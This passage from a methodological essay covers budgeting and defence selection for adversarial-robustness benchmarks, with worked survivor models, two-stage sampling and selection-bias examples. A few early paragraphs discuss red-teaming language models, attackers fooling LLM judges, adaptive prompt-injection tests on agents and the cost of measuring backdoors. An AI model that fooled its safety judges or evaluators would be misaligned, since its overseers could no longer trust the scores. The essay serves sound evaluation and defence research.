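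Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made almost every part of this work harder. PGD does not transfer easily to text, because text is made of discrete units and can't be changed by a small step in the harmful direction. A property such as "harmful" also has no loss function. In February 2025, when they first made this argument, handwritten attacks were still better than automated ones at finding the worst cases, so testing meant paying skilled people. Nasr and colleagues' results show that automated search has improved since then, but somebody still has to check what it finds.

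Checking the results also costs money. A program can check whether a classifier labelled a cat as a dog, but someone has to read a chatbot's answer to decide whether it would really help to build a weapon, and people who aren't experts in the subject often can't tell. Most researchers use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, and that attackers can fool the judge as well as the model. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can also score almost perfectly while missing everything the judge misses. Anyone running a benchmark with a model as judge therefore needs to pay people to check a sample of the judge's decisions.

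Training costs rule out some experiments. To measure a backdoor properly, researchers train one model on poisoned data and another on clean data. Abad and colleagues could do this for hundreds of settings with image classifiers. For a leading language model, one training run can cost millions of dollars, so testers have to use small models or plant the backdoor at a later stage of training, and the results may not carry over.

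Results on closed models may also be impossible to repeat. Companies update these models without announcing it, so a tester who returns after three months to add a defence may be attacking a different system. To keep the comparison fair, the tester has to retest all the earlier defences. Open models avoid this problem, though Rando and colleagues note that few were good at using tools, which matters for tests of prompt injection.

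One objection they discuss is that language-model security is expensive to study because researchers have taken on the real problem. The limit on pixel changes in image research was always artificial, and researchers could set similar limits for text, such as letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length. This is a practical option for a benchmark designer. A narrower threat model reduces the number of attacks to try and makes success easier to check, but it leaves out some of what real attackers do.

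#### The price of running agents

Testing agents adds a cost for every attempt, because each attempt runs the agent through a task. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 a run, without any attacks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of these benchmarks at about $800.

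At $1.84 a run, testing ten defences with one static attack on each of 100 tasks would cost $1,840. An adaptive attacker who tries 150 versions of the attack on each task would raise this to $276,000, not counting the cost of the model that writes the attacks. Stopping at the first successful attack would save a lot on weak defences but little on strong ones, so most of the money would go on testing the strong ones.

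The actual cost could be far from this estimate. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that in one set of tests, the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33 depending on how the researchers configured the agent. A pilot with the actual agent is therefore a better guide to the cost than a published average.

Waiting for prices to fall may not help either. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the overall cost of benchmarking has risen even though the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen, and running a single well-known coding benchmark on some models now costs thousands of dollars.

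## Dividing a fixed budget between breadth and depth

A designer who knows how much of the budget each test uses can work out how many defences to test and how hard to attack each one. A small model makes the trade-off easier to see, but its numbers are only illustrative, and its answers change a good deal when its assumptions change.

### What a survivor is worth

Suppose a benchmark has 40 candidate defences. Four are robust, meaning that no attack breaks them. Each of the other 36 survives t units of attack effort with probability exp(−rt), where r is the rate of breaks per unit of effort. With r = 0.5, a breakable defence takes two units to break on average. A unit could be a day of an expert's time or 100 GPU-hours. The testers have 80 units, and we assume for now that setting up a defence takes no effort.

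If they spend two units on each of the 40 defences, a breakable defence survives with probability exp(−1), or 0.37. They can expect 36 × 0.37 = 13.2 false survivors alongside the 4 robust defences. The chance that a given survivor is robust is then 4 / 17.2 = 0.23.

Now suppose they pick 8 defences at random and spend ten units on each. On average the 8 include 0.8 robust defences and 7.2 breakable ones. A breakable defence survives with probability exp(−5), or 0.0067, which leaves about 0.05 false survivors. A survivor is robust with probability 0.8 / 0.85 = 0.94. But 32 defences remain untested, including 3.2 of the robust ones on average, and the 8 have a 39% chance of containing no robust defence.

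Both designs waste effort on defences that the testers have already broken. When every defence gets two units, more than 26 of the 80 units are wasted this way. The testers could instead give each unbroken defence a small amount of effort in turn, drop it as soon as it breaks, and continue until the budget runs out.

To see how far this gets them, note that a share exp(−ru) of the breakable defences is still standing after u units. Adding up this share from 0 to t gives the average effort that a breakable defence absorbs, (1 − exp(−rt)) / r. Each robust defence absorbs the full t units. The budget therefore runs out when

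4t + 36 × 2 × (1 − exp(−0.5t)) = 80

The solution is t ≈ 4.2. About 17 units go to the robust defences and 63 to the breakable ones. A breakable defence now survives with probability exp(−2.1), or 0.12. That leaves 4.4 false survivors, so a survivor is robust with probability 4 / 8.4 = 0.48.

The same calculation for 30 defences picked at random gives a much better result.

| Design | Effort per survivor | Robust survivors | False survivors | Chance a survivor is robust | Untested |
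|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 defences, 2 units each | 2 | 4 | 13.2 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 8 defences, 10 units each | 10 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 32 |
| 40 defences, stopping at each break | 4.2 | 4 | 4.4 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 30 defences, stopping at each break | 8.9 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 10 |

Leaving out ten defences, nine of them breakable, frees the roughly 18 units needed to break those nine. The testers can use these units on the survivors, where they are worth most. With stopping, testing 30 defences gives almost the same confidence in a survivor as testing 8 did without it. These figures are averages, and in an unlucky run several breakable defences would take longer to break and use up the budget early.

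Stopping the attack on each defence at its first clear failure also has drawbacks. The testers must decide beforehand what counts as a break, and they can't rank the broken defences afterwards.

Set-up work is a reason to test fewer defences. If installing each defence takes one unit and attacks still stop at each break, the chance that a survivor is robust is 0.18 with 40 defences, 0.32 with 30 and 0.98 with 20. Installing and breaking a breakable defence now takes three units on average, so the 36 breakable defences among 40 would take 108 units, which is more than the whole budget, while the 18 among 20 would take 54. A designer can use real estimates to check that installing and breaking the weak defences would leave a good part of the budget for the strong ones.

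The probability that a surviving defence is robust also depends on the share of candidates that were robust at the start. The odds that a survivor is robust are the starting odds multiplied by exp(rt). Here the odds start at 1 to 9 and each unit of effort multiplies them by 1.65, so a defence must survive 8.8 units to be 90% likely to be robust. If half the candidates were robust, 4.4 units would be enough.

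### How many inputs to test on each defence

Testers also have to decide how many images or tasks to use for each defence. When the goal is to estimate the average robust accuracy of a population of defences, this is the two-stage sampling problem, which statisticians have already solved.

The standard application is a household survey, in which the surveyors choose some villages and then interview some people in each. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, take the solution from William Cochran's 1977 textbook. With defences in place of villages and test inputs in place of people, the best number of inputs per defence is

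m = (s_w / s_b) × √(c₁ / c₂)

Here s_w is the within-defence spread, the standard deviation of a defence's results across inputs, and s_b is the between-defence spread, the standard deviation of the defences' true robust accuracies. Setting up one more defence uses c₁ of the budget, and testing one more input uses c₂. This m gives the smallest random error for a fixed budget if the testers draw both defences and inputs at random.

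In Aliaga and Ren's surveys, the best number of women to interview in each place ranged from 13 in Jordan and Haiti to 47 in Togo, where reaching another place cost 52 times as much as another interview. How much the places or groups differ from one another matters as much as the costs. In a worked example from the lecture notes *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025), the best design for a fixed budget samples about 2 members from each of 8 groups when the groups are very different, but 17 members from each of about 4 groups when they are similar.

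Suppose the within-defence spread is 50 percentage points, the largest it can be when each input is scored as right or wrong, and the between-defence spread is 15 points. If setting up each defence takes 20 GPU-hours and each input takes 0.02, then m = 3.33 × √1,000, or about 105 inputs per defence.

With 2,000 GPU-hours, the testers could run 105 inputs on each of 90 defences, and the standard error of the average would be 1.7 points. If they ran all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on each defence, they could test only 9 defences, and the standard error would be 5 points. The exact number of inputs hardly matters near the optimum, since 50 inputs on each of 95 defences also gives a standard error of 1.7 points. The best number is lower for slower attacks. It is 32 for Du and colleagues' exact-gradient attack, which took 13 minutes per image.

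These numbers suit an average over many defences and nothing else, since about 100 inputs per defence are too few for most rankings.

The testers must also account for the similarity between results from the same defence when they calculate the standard error. If they treated the 9,450 results as independent, they would get a standard error of 0.5 points instead of 1.7. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found a similar effect when they ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 coding problems. Pooling all the runs made the margins of error for new problems about half as wide as they should have been. With correct margins, 12 of 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

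Zhou and colleagues use the same square-root formula to choose the number of repeats per problem. They found that unlimited repeats would narrow the median model's margin of error by only 14%, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) cites similar findings from search-engine research, where covering more topics can improve comparisons for the same amount of human judging.

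But breadth isn't always the better choice. In *DepthBenchCAD*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested systems that write computer-aided design programs, checking whether each design still worked after somebody edited its dimensions. With the budget fixed, they raised the number of edits checked per program from 4 to 16. For one system, this cut the number of programs they could test from 184 to 48 and raised the squared error of the estimated failure rate by 69%. For another, the error fell by 58%. Deeper checking helps when generating each program uses a lot of the budget and the results vary a lot from one edit to the next.

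Estimates of spread and resource use from separate calibration tasks correctly predicted whether deeper checking would help in 19 of 20 comparisons. However, full calibration used two to almost six times the resources of the evaluation itself, and always checking 16 edits did slightly better on average than the calibrated designs. A designer probably needs only rough estimates from a small pilot.

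### Why more defences do not correct a weak attack

The sampling formula minimises random error. Yang and colleagues explicitly leave out worst-case risk, which is the quantity a security benchmark needs. An attack that misses weak spots adds a bias, b, the average amount by which it overstates robust accuracy. With n defences and m inputs on each, the mean squared error of the benchmark's average is roughly

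b² + s_b² / n + s_w² / (nm)

Adding defences shrinks only the last two terms. If the attack in the example above overstates robust accuracy by 10 points, the typical error is 10.1 points with 90 defences and 10.0 with 900.

A stronger attack would help far more. Suppose it takes ten times as long per input but reduces the bias to 3 points. The best design for the same 2,000 GPU-hours is then to test each of 75 defences on 33 inputs, and the typical error falls to 3.6 points.

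A count of survivors is biased in the same way, as the earlier example with 100 defences showed. In the survivor model, if 10% of the defences are robust, attacking each with two units of effort leaves an expected 43% unbroken, however many defences there are. Attacking each of 8 randomly chosen defences with ten units leaves an expected 10.6% unbroken. An estimate from such a small sample is usually off by about 10 percentage points, which is still much less than the 33-point error from using two units on each defence.

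Testers who knew r could correct for the bias by subtracting the false survivors they expect, but the correction is sensitive to errors in r. If they assumed r = 0.5 when the true rate was 0.4, they would estimate that 22% of the defences were robust.

Random error needs a different remedy, pooling the results. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared two ways of deciding whether one language model's success rate on a prompt was below a threshold. Using all 128 responses in one estimate gave more reproducible verdicts than splitting them into four blocks of 32 and requiring all four to agree. A benchmark that labels defences "pass" or "fail" should likewise pool its attack attempts, but pooling would not show whether an untried attack would succeed.

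### Searching for the best of many options

Researchers have also studied how to divide a budget when the aim is to find one good option, such as a defence for a developer to deploy, but their results only partly apply here.

#### The breadth–depth dilemma

*Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) models a decision maker who faces many options, each with an unknown probability of success. The decision maker has C samples, each of which shows one success or failure, and must allocate them all before seeing any results. They then choose the option that looks best.

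If each option's probability of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the samples are split evenly among the options tried, the best policy with up to about 5 samples is to try that many options once each. As the number of samples, C, grows large, the best policy approaches trying √C options with √C samples each. With 100 samples, that means taking ten samples from each of ten options and none from the rest. By the paper's formula, the chosen option then succeeds 87% of the time on average, compared with 67% after one sample from each of 100 options and 66% after 50 samples from each of two.

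Spreading samples across more options is better when good options are scarce. When most options were poor, sampling each option only once stopped being best at a budget of about 10 samples, and the best number of options to sample grew roughly as C to the power 0.64, where C is the total number of samples. A benchmark probably resembles this case, because most published defences that researchers have attacked adaptively turned out to be breakable.

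*Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2021) replaces the separate samples with observation time, which the decision maker can divide as finely as they like. Longer observation averages out more noise. Capacity, C, is the total time multiplied by the variance of the options' true values and divided by the variance of the noise. At small capacities, it is best to split the time evenly between exactly five options, whatever the distribution of their values. At large capacities, the best number of options, M, grows more slowly than capacity. For normally distributed values, M log M ≈ C, so the best number is about 30 when capacity is 100.

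In the survivor model, testing an intermediate number of defences is also best if the developer deploys one survivor at random. If the testers spend each defence's full share of effort even after breaking it, the chance of deploying a robust defence is about 24% when they spread the effort over all 40 defences and 59% when they concentrate it on 8. The best even split gives about seven units each to 11 or 12 defences and raises the chance to 67%.

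The square-root rule itself does not apply to attacks. In both models, observations can err in either direction, and their average approaches the truth as samples accumulate. An attack can err only by making a defence look too strong, and repeating it can produce the same wrong score indefinitely.

A successful attack is also far more informative than a failed sample in these models, because one sound break settles whether a defence is broken, while one failed sample only slightly lowers an option's estimated value. Stopping after a break therefore helps a lot, and the even splits that suit a decision maker without feedback waste effort in a benchmark. Moreno-Bote and colleagues tested a version with feedback, in which the decision maker samples in waves and keeps only the most successful options. The best first wave was broader, and later waves concentrated on fewer options. The plain square-root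 rule still came within 9% of the best result, but the gain from feedback can be much larger with attacks.

#### Many candidates or longer tests

Engineers tuning a machine-learning model face a similar choice between training many configurations briefly and training a few for longer. If they divide a budget B among n configurations, each gets B/n on average. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) calls the choice of n the "n versus B/n" problem.

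Successive halving trains all the configurations for a short time, discards the worse half, gives the rest more training, and repeats until one remains. It may discard a good configuration that improves slowly at first. Two configurations can be safely told apart once each one's error differs from its final value by no more than half the gap between the two final values. When final errors are close or errors settle slowly, it is therefore better to try fewer configurations and train each for longer.

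Since nobody knows these quantities in advance, Hyperband tries several values of n. In one example, the most aggressive run starts 81 configurations with 1 unit of training each, then keeps 27 for 3 units, 9 for 9 units, 3 for 27 units and 1 for 81 units. The least aggressive run trains 5 configurations for the full 81 units. The other runs fall in between.

Li and colleagues prove that Hyperband needs only logarithmic factors more budget than successive halving with the best n. They also compare successive halving with an even split of the budget. Suppose the gap between a configuration's current and final error shrinks in proportion to training time to the power −1/α, and the share of configurations within Δ of the best is proportional to Δ^β. Ignoring logarithmic factors, finding a configuration within Δ of the best takes a budget proportional to (1/Δ)^(α+β) with an even split and (1/Δ)^max(α,β)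 with successive halving. If α and β are both 2, getting ten times closer to the best takes 10,000 times the budget with an even split and about 100 times with halving. In their experiments tuning image classifiers, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search.

This theory is closer to adversarial testing than the sampling models are, because it does not treat error as random noise. It requires only that each configuration's error approach a final value, and that a single shrinking bound limit how far any configuration's error can be from its final value. Measured robust accuracy also levels off as an attack continues, but it may level off at the wrong value, as it did for k-Winners-Take-All under PGD.

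Discarding the worst half can therefore remove the best defence. Suppose defence A has a true robust accuracy of 45% and the first attack measures it correctly, while defence B scores 89% because the attack doesn't work on it. Successive halving discards A and keeps B, which a better attack might reduce to zero. In practice, rankings change as attacks get deeper. A benchmark can safely drop a defence for falling below a fixed standard, because its true score can't be higher than its measured score, but dropping it for scoring below its rivals relies on their scores being accurate.

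Unequal effort also biases comparisons between defences. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) studies which models to test on which items under a fixed budget. It estimates each model's ability from its average score so far, which is fair if the items come in an unbiased order. No order of attacks makes this estimate fair, because further attacks on a defence can only lower its score. The defences that testers attack most therefore tend to look worse than those they leave alone.

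### When breaks are harder to find

The survivor model assumes that all breakable defences are equally hard to break, that attacks fail independently of one another, and that any kind of effort produces breaks at a steady rate. None of these assumptions holds for real defences, and the resulting errors generally make surviving defences look more trustworthy than they are.

#### Unequal difficulty

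Suppose that half of the breakable defences have r = 0.9 and half have r = 0.1, so the average is still 0.5. Spending two units on each of 40 defences now leaves 17.7 false survivors instead of 13.2, and the chance that a survivor is robust falls from 0.23 to 0.18. The deep design is affected much more. Ten units per defence break almost all the easy defences, but 37% of the hard ones survive. The chance that a survivor is robust falls from 0.94 to 0.38, and restoring it to 0.94 would take about 43 units per defence.

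For the same average rate, unequal difficulty always leaves more false survivors than equal difficulty, because extra effort on easy defences does not make up for too little effort on hard ones. Unequal difficulty also makes progress misleading, since breaks come quickly at first and then become rare, as they would if only robust defences were left. Testers should record the effort each break took, but a lull in breaks is weak evidence that the remaining defences are robust.

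#### Shared blind spots

The testers' attacks may all fail for the same reason. Suppose that 9 of the 36 breakable defences defeat every attack the testers have. Even unlimited effort would leave these 9 unbroken, along with the 4 robust defences, so the chance that a surviving defence is robust could not exceed 4 / 13, or 0.31. Spending ten units on each of 8 random defences already gives 0.30, so more effort with the same attacks could barely raise the chance.

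When testing a single defence, trying different attacks helps more than running longer ones. Croce and Hein broke one of the models they tested by changing only the loss function. Scionis and colleagues describe AutoAE, an algorithm that divides a fixed number of attack steps among several attacks. It divides the budget for depth within one defence, and helps only if at least one of the available attacks works.

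Another check takes little effort and can reveal some blind spots. Scionis and colleagues note that Carlini and colleagues recommended testing at several limits on the size of the change to the picture. An attacker who can change every pixel without limit can replace the whole picture, so accuracy should fall to about zero as the limit rises. If it levels off well above zero, the attack is failing. A steady fall to zero doesn't prove that the attack is strong at the smaller limit the defence was designed for.

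#### Breaks that need an idea

The model also wrongly treats computation and expert time as interchangeable. In the attack on k-Winners-Take-All, r was close to zero until Tramèr and colleagues understood why PGD was failing, and high afterwards. A benchmark that reports only GPU-hours can therefore make a defence look thoroughly tested when nobody has thought about how it works. A better benchmark would budget expert time separately and report both.

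Testing more defences can also take less effort per defence, because one idea can work on several related defences. Suppose an expert needs ten units of effort to find a weakness, and half a unit to exploit it in each defence that shares it. Breaking one defence takes 10.5 units, but breaking six that share the weakness takes 13, or about 2.2 each. Testers who choose defences entirely at random may miss this advantage. Those who attack a family of defences together break more for the same effort, but learn less about other kinds of defence.

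## Choosing which defences to include

Choosing defences at random would keep a benchmark's statistics simple, but testers usually follow a selection rule, such as "published at a leading conference" or "comes with working code". Although most of these rules are sensible, each leaves out a particular kind of defence, which can change the benchmark's result.

### What common selection rules leave out

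Testers often combine several rules. Abad and colleagues narrowed 183 backdoor defences to about 15 by requiring working public code and including at least one defence from each main category. Where a category held several, they preferred work from 2022 to 2024. They also favoured defences that were easy to connect to their test system.

A benchmark that only includes defences accepted at leading venues leaves out those published in journals, preprints or smaller conferences, and those that companies use without publishing. Abad and colleagues searched nine conferences for their survey, but had to add the second and third most popular baselines (older defences that papers use for comparison) by hand because neither had appeared at any of the nine. Reviewers may filter out some weak defences, which would make the field look stronger than it is, but acceptance doesn't guarantee that a defence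 works, as the case of Sabre shows. The type of venue also matters, since roughly 67% of the surveyed defences from security conferences considered an adaptive attacker, compared with around 55% of those from AI conferences.

About 80% of the surveyed papers provide source code. Requiring code therefore excludes about a fifth of them, and requiring code that still runs excludes many more, especially older ones. If careless researchers are less likely to release working code, requiring it also makes the field look stronger than it is.

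Favouring defences with tidy code can raise attackers' success rates. *AutoAdvExBench*, which tests whether language models can break image-classifier defences without human help, includes 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises. In the version published in 2025, a group of attacking agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the defences in ordinary research code. The two sets contain different defences, which may explain some of the gap. In an earlier round of tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, an outdated library. The best model broke 11 of 51 research implementations, or 22%. If all 16 were among those 51, leaving them out would have raised its success rate to 31%.

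Testers often include only one defence per idea, because the same attack tends to break variants of an idea. How this affects the result depends on which idea people have copied. For image classifiers, it was adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which describes a public leaderboard for image-classifier defences, names two well-known adversarially trained models that had withstood many thorough evaluations.

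Suppose 40 of 100 defences are variants of one robust idea, and the other 60 are five versions each of 12 breakable ideas. Then 60% of the defences are breakable, but a tester who takes one defence per idea will break 12 of 13, or 92%. If the much-copied idea were breakable and the other 12 were robust, the same rule would make the field look too robust.

Choosing the most cited defences covers well-known ones but leaves out new and obscure ones. Popular defences have also been attacked more often. Croce and colleagues noted that researchers routinely tried new attacks on the same two public models, so some attacks might suit those models unusually well. A popular defence can then look weaker than an obscure one that is no better. Citations may not indicate quality either. In bioinformatics, *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice* found that neither citation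 counts nor choice of journal indicated accurate software.

A benchmark that favours recent defences leaves out older ones that could serve as fixed points for comparison. Favouring recent defences also tends to raise scores if the attacks are old, because the designers probably knew those attacks and made sure their defences withstood them. The newest of the five most common attacks in the backdoor survey dates from 2021.

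A leaderboard that relies on voluntary submissions gets defences whose designers expect a good score and misses those that have been abandoned. Volunteers may also supply too few attacks. An earlier site, RobustML, collected designers' claims and left the community to test them, but Croce and colleagues found that outside evaluations were too infrequent to give a full picture of the field.

Submitters who can test privately can choose which score to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies tried several variants on Chatbot Arena, a ranking of language models, and could withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 2 points, the best score will be about 4 points too high on average.

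RobustBench took most of its entries from papers at leading conferences, but excluded defences that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation procedure on every input. Zero gradients give PGD no direction in which to search. Croce and colleagues argued that all three kinds of defence often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. The exclusions keep out many defences that only appear robust, but also any good defence that has one of these properties. Croce and colleagues accepted that this could bias the leaderboard and planned to relax the rules if reliable standard tests appeared.

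### From 612,495 papers to 51 implementations

The selection for *AutoAdvExBench* shows how quickly several rules shrink a field.

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Collect almost every paper uploaded to the preprint server arXiv in ten years | 612,495 |
| Use a simple statistical classifier to find papers on adversarial machine learning | just over 10,000 |
| Ask the language model GPT-4o to pick out possible defences, accepting many false alarms | 1,652 |
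| Drop papers without a link to code, then check the rest by hand for genuine and distinct defences | 211 |
| Try for a few hours to run each one | 46 |

The 46 papers gave 51 implementations from 40 code repositories, because some papers propose several defences and other researchers had reimplemented some of these defences.

The first two cuts mostly remove papers on other subjects, but the next one takes judgement. Dozens of variants of adversarial training differ in ways that matter to someone training a model but not to someone attacking it, so the benchmark's developers aimed to include only one or a few. If these variants are among the more robust defences, leaving most of them out makes the remaining set easier to break than the field as a whole.

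The last step removed 78% of the 211 papers, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. The developers stress that they are not claiming these papers contain errors, since they often couldn't recreate the software environment.

They also warn that a successful attack on one of the 51 implementations is not a definitive break of the defence, because they may have chosen poor settings or used a simplified version. This matters little when comparing attackers, who all face the same 51 programs. Someone who wants to judge the defences would have to repeat each successful attack on the designers' best version. That person would also have to count each defence once, since defences coded by several people carry extra weight in the total of 51.

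### Seven defences out of 49

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) attacked a small set of defences chosen from a larger survey. Graph neural networks classify the members of a network partly by their connections, such as sorting scientific papers by subject using the citations between them. An attacker tries to cause mistakes by adding or removing connections.

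They sorted 49 published defences into categories and attacked seven. They usually chose the most cited defence in a category, favouring those with public code. They chose two from one category because it contained two popular methods that worked very differently. They left out ten defences based on robust training, as Tramèr and colleagues had done for image classifiers, and three miscellaneous ones. The seven therefore represent 36 defences, and readers can infer little about the other 13 from the results.

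Mujkanovic and colleagues chose all seven defences before running any experiments and reported every result. Many of the defences did badly with their designers' own settings, so the researchers tuned each one to be more robust without losing clean accuracy. They tuned an undefended network in the same way for comparison.

The robustness score combines accuracy over many limits on the number of connections the attacker could change. Adaptive attacks reduced this score by 40% on average, compared with attacks designed for an undefended network. When the attacker tried to cause as many errors as possible across the whole network, almost half of the defences did worse than no defence. Two defences, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, stayed somewhat more robust than the undefended network in some settings, but by less than their designers had reported.

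The effort varied a lot even within this small set. A first working attack took about half an hour for the Jaccard-GCN defence and three days for SVD-GCN.

The attacks also provide a quick test for the defences left out. Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered networks that their attacks produced, and anyone can run another defence on them. A defence that loses its advantage on any of these networks is not robust. Passing is much weaker evidence that a defence is robust. SVD-GCN would have partly passed a test made from the attacks on the other six defences, but the attack designed for it broke it completely.

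### What a clean sweep proves

Suppose testers draw 13 defences at random from a large field and break all of them. If a share p of the field is breakable, the chance of this result is p¹³. They can find the lowest plausible value of p by setting this chance to 5%:

p¹³ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.79

They can then say with 95% confidence that at least 79% of the field is breakable. Seven breaks out of seven would give a lower bound of 65%, and a lower bound of 95% would require 59 out of 59. If one of the 13 defences survived, the bound would fall from 79% to 68%.

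This bound holds even if the attacks are weak, as long as every break is genuine. A missed break only means that the true share is higher than the testers found.

The calculation holds only if the defences are drawn at random. Suppose that half of all defences are robust, but that testers can tell from a paper whether a defence is breakable with 95% accuracy. If they pick 13 that look breakable, they have a 51% chance of breaking all 13. With a random draw, the chance would be about 1 in 8,000. Breaking every defence in a hand-picked set may therefore show more about the testers' skill at spotting weak defences than about how robust defences are in general.

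Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied, but they had chosen them deliberately, so the 79% bound does not apply. On its own, such a result proves only that those thirteen are breakable, which would be 4% of a field of 300 defences.

A diverse set of defences can still reveal problems shared across a field. All seven graph defences lost much of their reported robustness, although they worked in very different ways. This suggests that the fault lay in how the field tested its defences rather than in one technique or one careless group. Readers therefore have reason to doubt the published score of another defence from the same categories, even without an estimate of how many would fail.

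If testers pick the strongest defence in each category and break it, the weaker ones probably fail too. But testers need a way to identify the strongest one, and citation counts may not be a good measure of strength.

### How the other defences change a result

How a defence ranks depends on which others are on the list, even though whether it is broken does not. Researchers can therefore make a new defence look better, without changing its score, by comparing it with weaker ones.

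#### Old and weak baselines

The newest of the five most common baselines in the backdoor survey dates from 2021, and a few papers did not compare their defence with any other. A defence from 2025 could beat all five baselines and still be worse than one from 2023.

A badly tuned baseline has the same effect as an old one. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that models become worse at resisting attacks on new images if adversarial training continues too long. Stopping earlier brought the original PGD version of the method level with the best newer ones. In one CIFAR-10 test, early stopping cut the error rate under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%. Virtually all the progress reported since the original method could therefore have been achieved without the newer algorithms.

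McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, counted how often weak baselines appear in another field, the use of machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard methods, 60 had used a weak baseline. Some had chosen an inefficient standard method, and others had run a good one at much higher accuracy than their own, which made it slow. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the results with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. The rate may be different among papers on defences, but people who design defences have the same reasons to prefer a weak baseline.

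*Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan, 2026) covers 28 studies of methods for choosing which columns of a data table to use. For each study, they calculated the share of datasets on which the new method beat every baseline. Studies from before 2010 used 2.6 baselines and 3.4 datasets on average, and the new methods won on every dataset. Studies from the 2020s used 7.7 baselines and 11 datasets, and the new methods won on 68.5% of datasets.

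Some of this fall would happen anyway, because beating eight rivals is harder than beating three. Improvements may also be harder to find in a mature field. The numbers of datasets, baselines and new methods together explained only a third of the variation in win rates. But if all methods were equally good, a new one would beat eight baselines on about one dataset in nine, so 68.5% is still far above chance. Either the new methods were much better or their inventors chose favourable comparisons.

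#### Choosing the comparison afterwards

Researchers who choose datasets after seeing the results can make a mediocre method look excellent. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024), Roque, Soares and colleagues tested 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets, then looked for small selections of datasets that favoured each method. With four datasets, a typical number for papers in that field, six of the 13 methods could appear best and ten could appear in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

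Even a pointless method can win on selected datasets. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a deliberately silly method that discards the first quarter of every data series. It beat the standard method on all twenty datasets chosen to make it look good, but tests on the whole archive showed that it was a bad idea. Outsiders usually can't tell whether researchers chose such a subset before or after seeing the results.

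The same trick works with baselines. Suppose a new defence would rank sixth in a field of 16. Against five older defences drawn at random, it would come first only 8% of the time. But someone who chooses the baselines can make it come first by picking all five from the ten older defences that are worse, and there are 252 ways to do that.

#### Scores that depend on the pool

Some benchmarks build the comparison into the score itself. *TabPFN-3* (2026) uses a measure called improvability from TabArena, a benchmark of methods for tables of data. It shows how far a method's error is above the lowest error in the pool:

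improvability = (the method's error − the lowest error) / the method's error

Suppose a defence has a 40% error rate under attack and the best defence in the pool has 30%. Its improvability is 25%, and a lower figure is better. Adding a defence with a 10% error rate raises the figure to 75%, although the first defence has not changed. If a stronger attack then raises the new defence's error rate to 90%, the figure returns to 25%. One defence that seems robust only because it was tested with weak attacks can therefore distort the scores of every other defence in the pool.

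Average win rates have a similar problem. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that a model's win rate can fall when a rival moves above it, even if the model's own results stay the same. In practice the changes may be small. *EigenBench* (2025), which measures how well language models' behaviour fits a set of values, tested adding two models to a pool of four. Most scores hardly moved, but Grok 4 fell from 1501 to 1478 and GPT 4.1 rose from 1482 to 1487, so they swapped places.

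The result of a statistical test can also depend on which methods are in the pool. One common test ranks all the methods on each dataset and compares their average ranks. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) points out that researchers can widen their method's lead in this test by including weaker versions of it.

Suppose a new defence and an old one each win on half the datasets, so both have an average rank of 1.5. The researchers then add three weaker variants of the new defence. The new defence still comes second where the old one wins, but the old one comes fifth where the new one wins, because the variants take second to fourth place. The new defence's average rank stays at 1.5, while the old one's worsens to 3.

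Benavoli and colleagues also tried the test on real classifiers. The difference between the same two classifiers was statistically significant in seven of ten different pools of four. They recommend tests that use only the results of the two methods being compared, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which found a significant difference whatever else was in the pool.

### A procedure for choosing

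A designer can avoid most of these problems by making the choices in a fixed order.

1. Define the field. Write down the type of attack, the dates and the places to search, and add a rule for important defences published elsewhere.

2. Set the entry criteria. *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* recommends including every available method or using criteria that do not favour any of them, and justifying the omission of any widely used one. "The code runs after two days of work" is a usable criterion. "The defence is interesting" is not.

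3. Draw part of the list at random. With room for 20 defences, the testers could draw 12 at random and choose the other 8 because they are popular, have high published scores or are realistic options for deployment. Only the 12 should count towards an estimate of how many defences fail. If all 12 break, at least 78% of the eligible defences are breakable, with 95% confidence. The other 8 make the benchmark more useful to readers who care about those particular defences.

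4. Add an undefended model and a simple, well-tuned baseline. Give every defence the same tuning effort. Publish each one's own robust accuracy or attack success rate alongside any ranking, so that readers can still use the old results after the pool changes.

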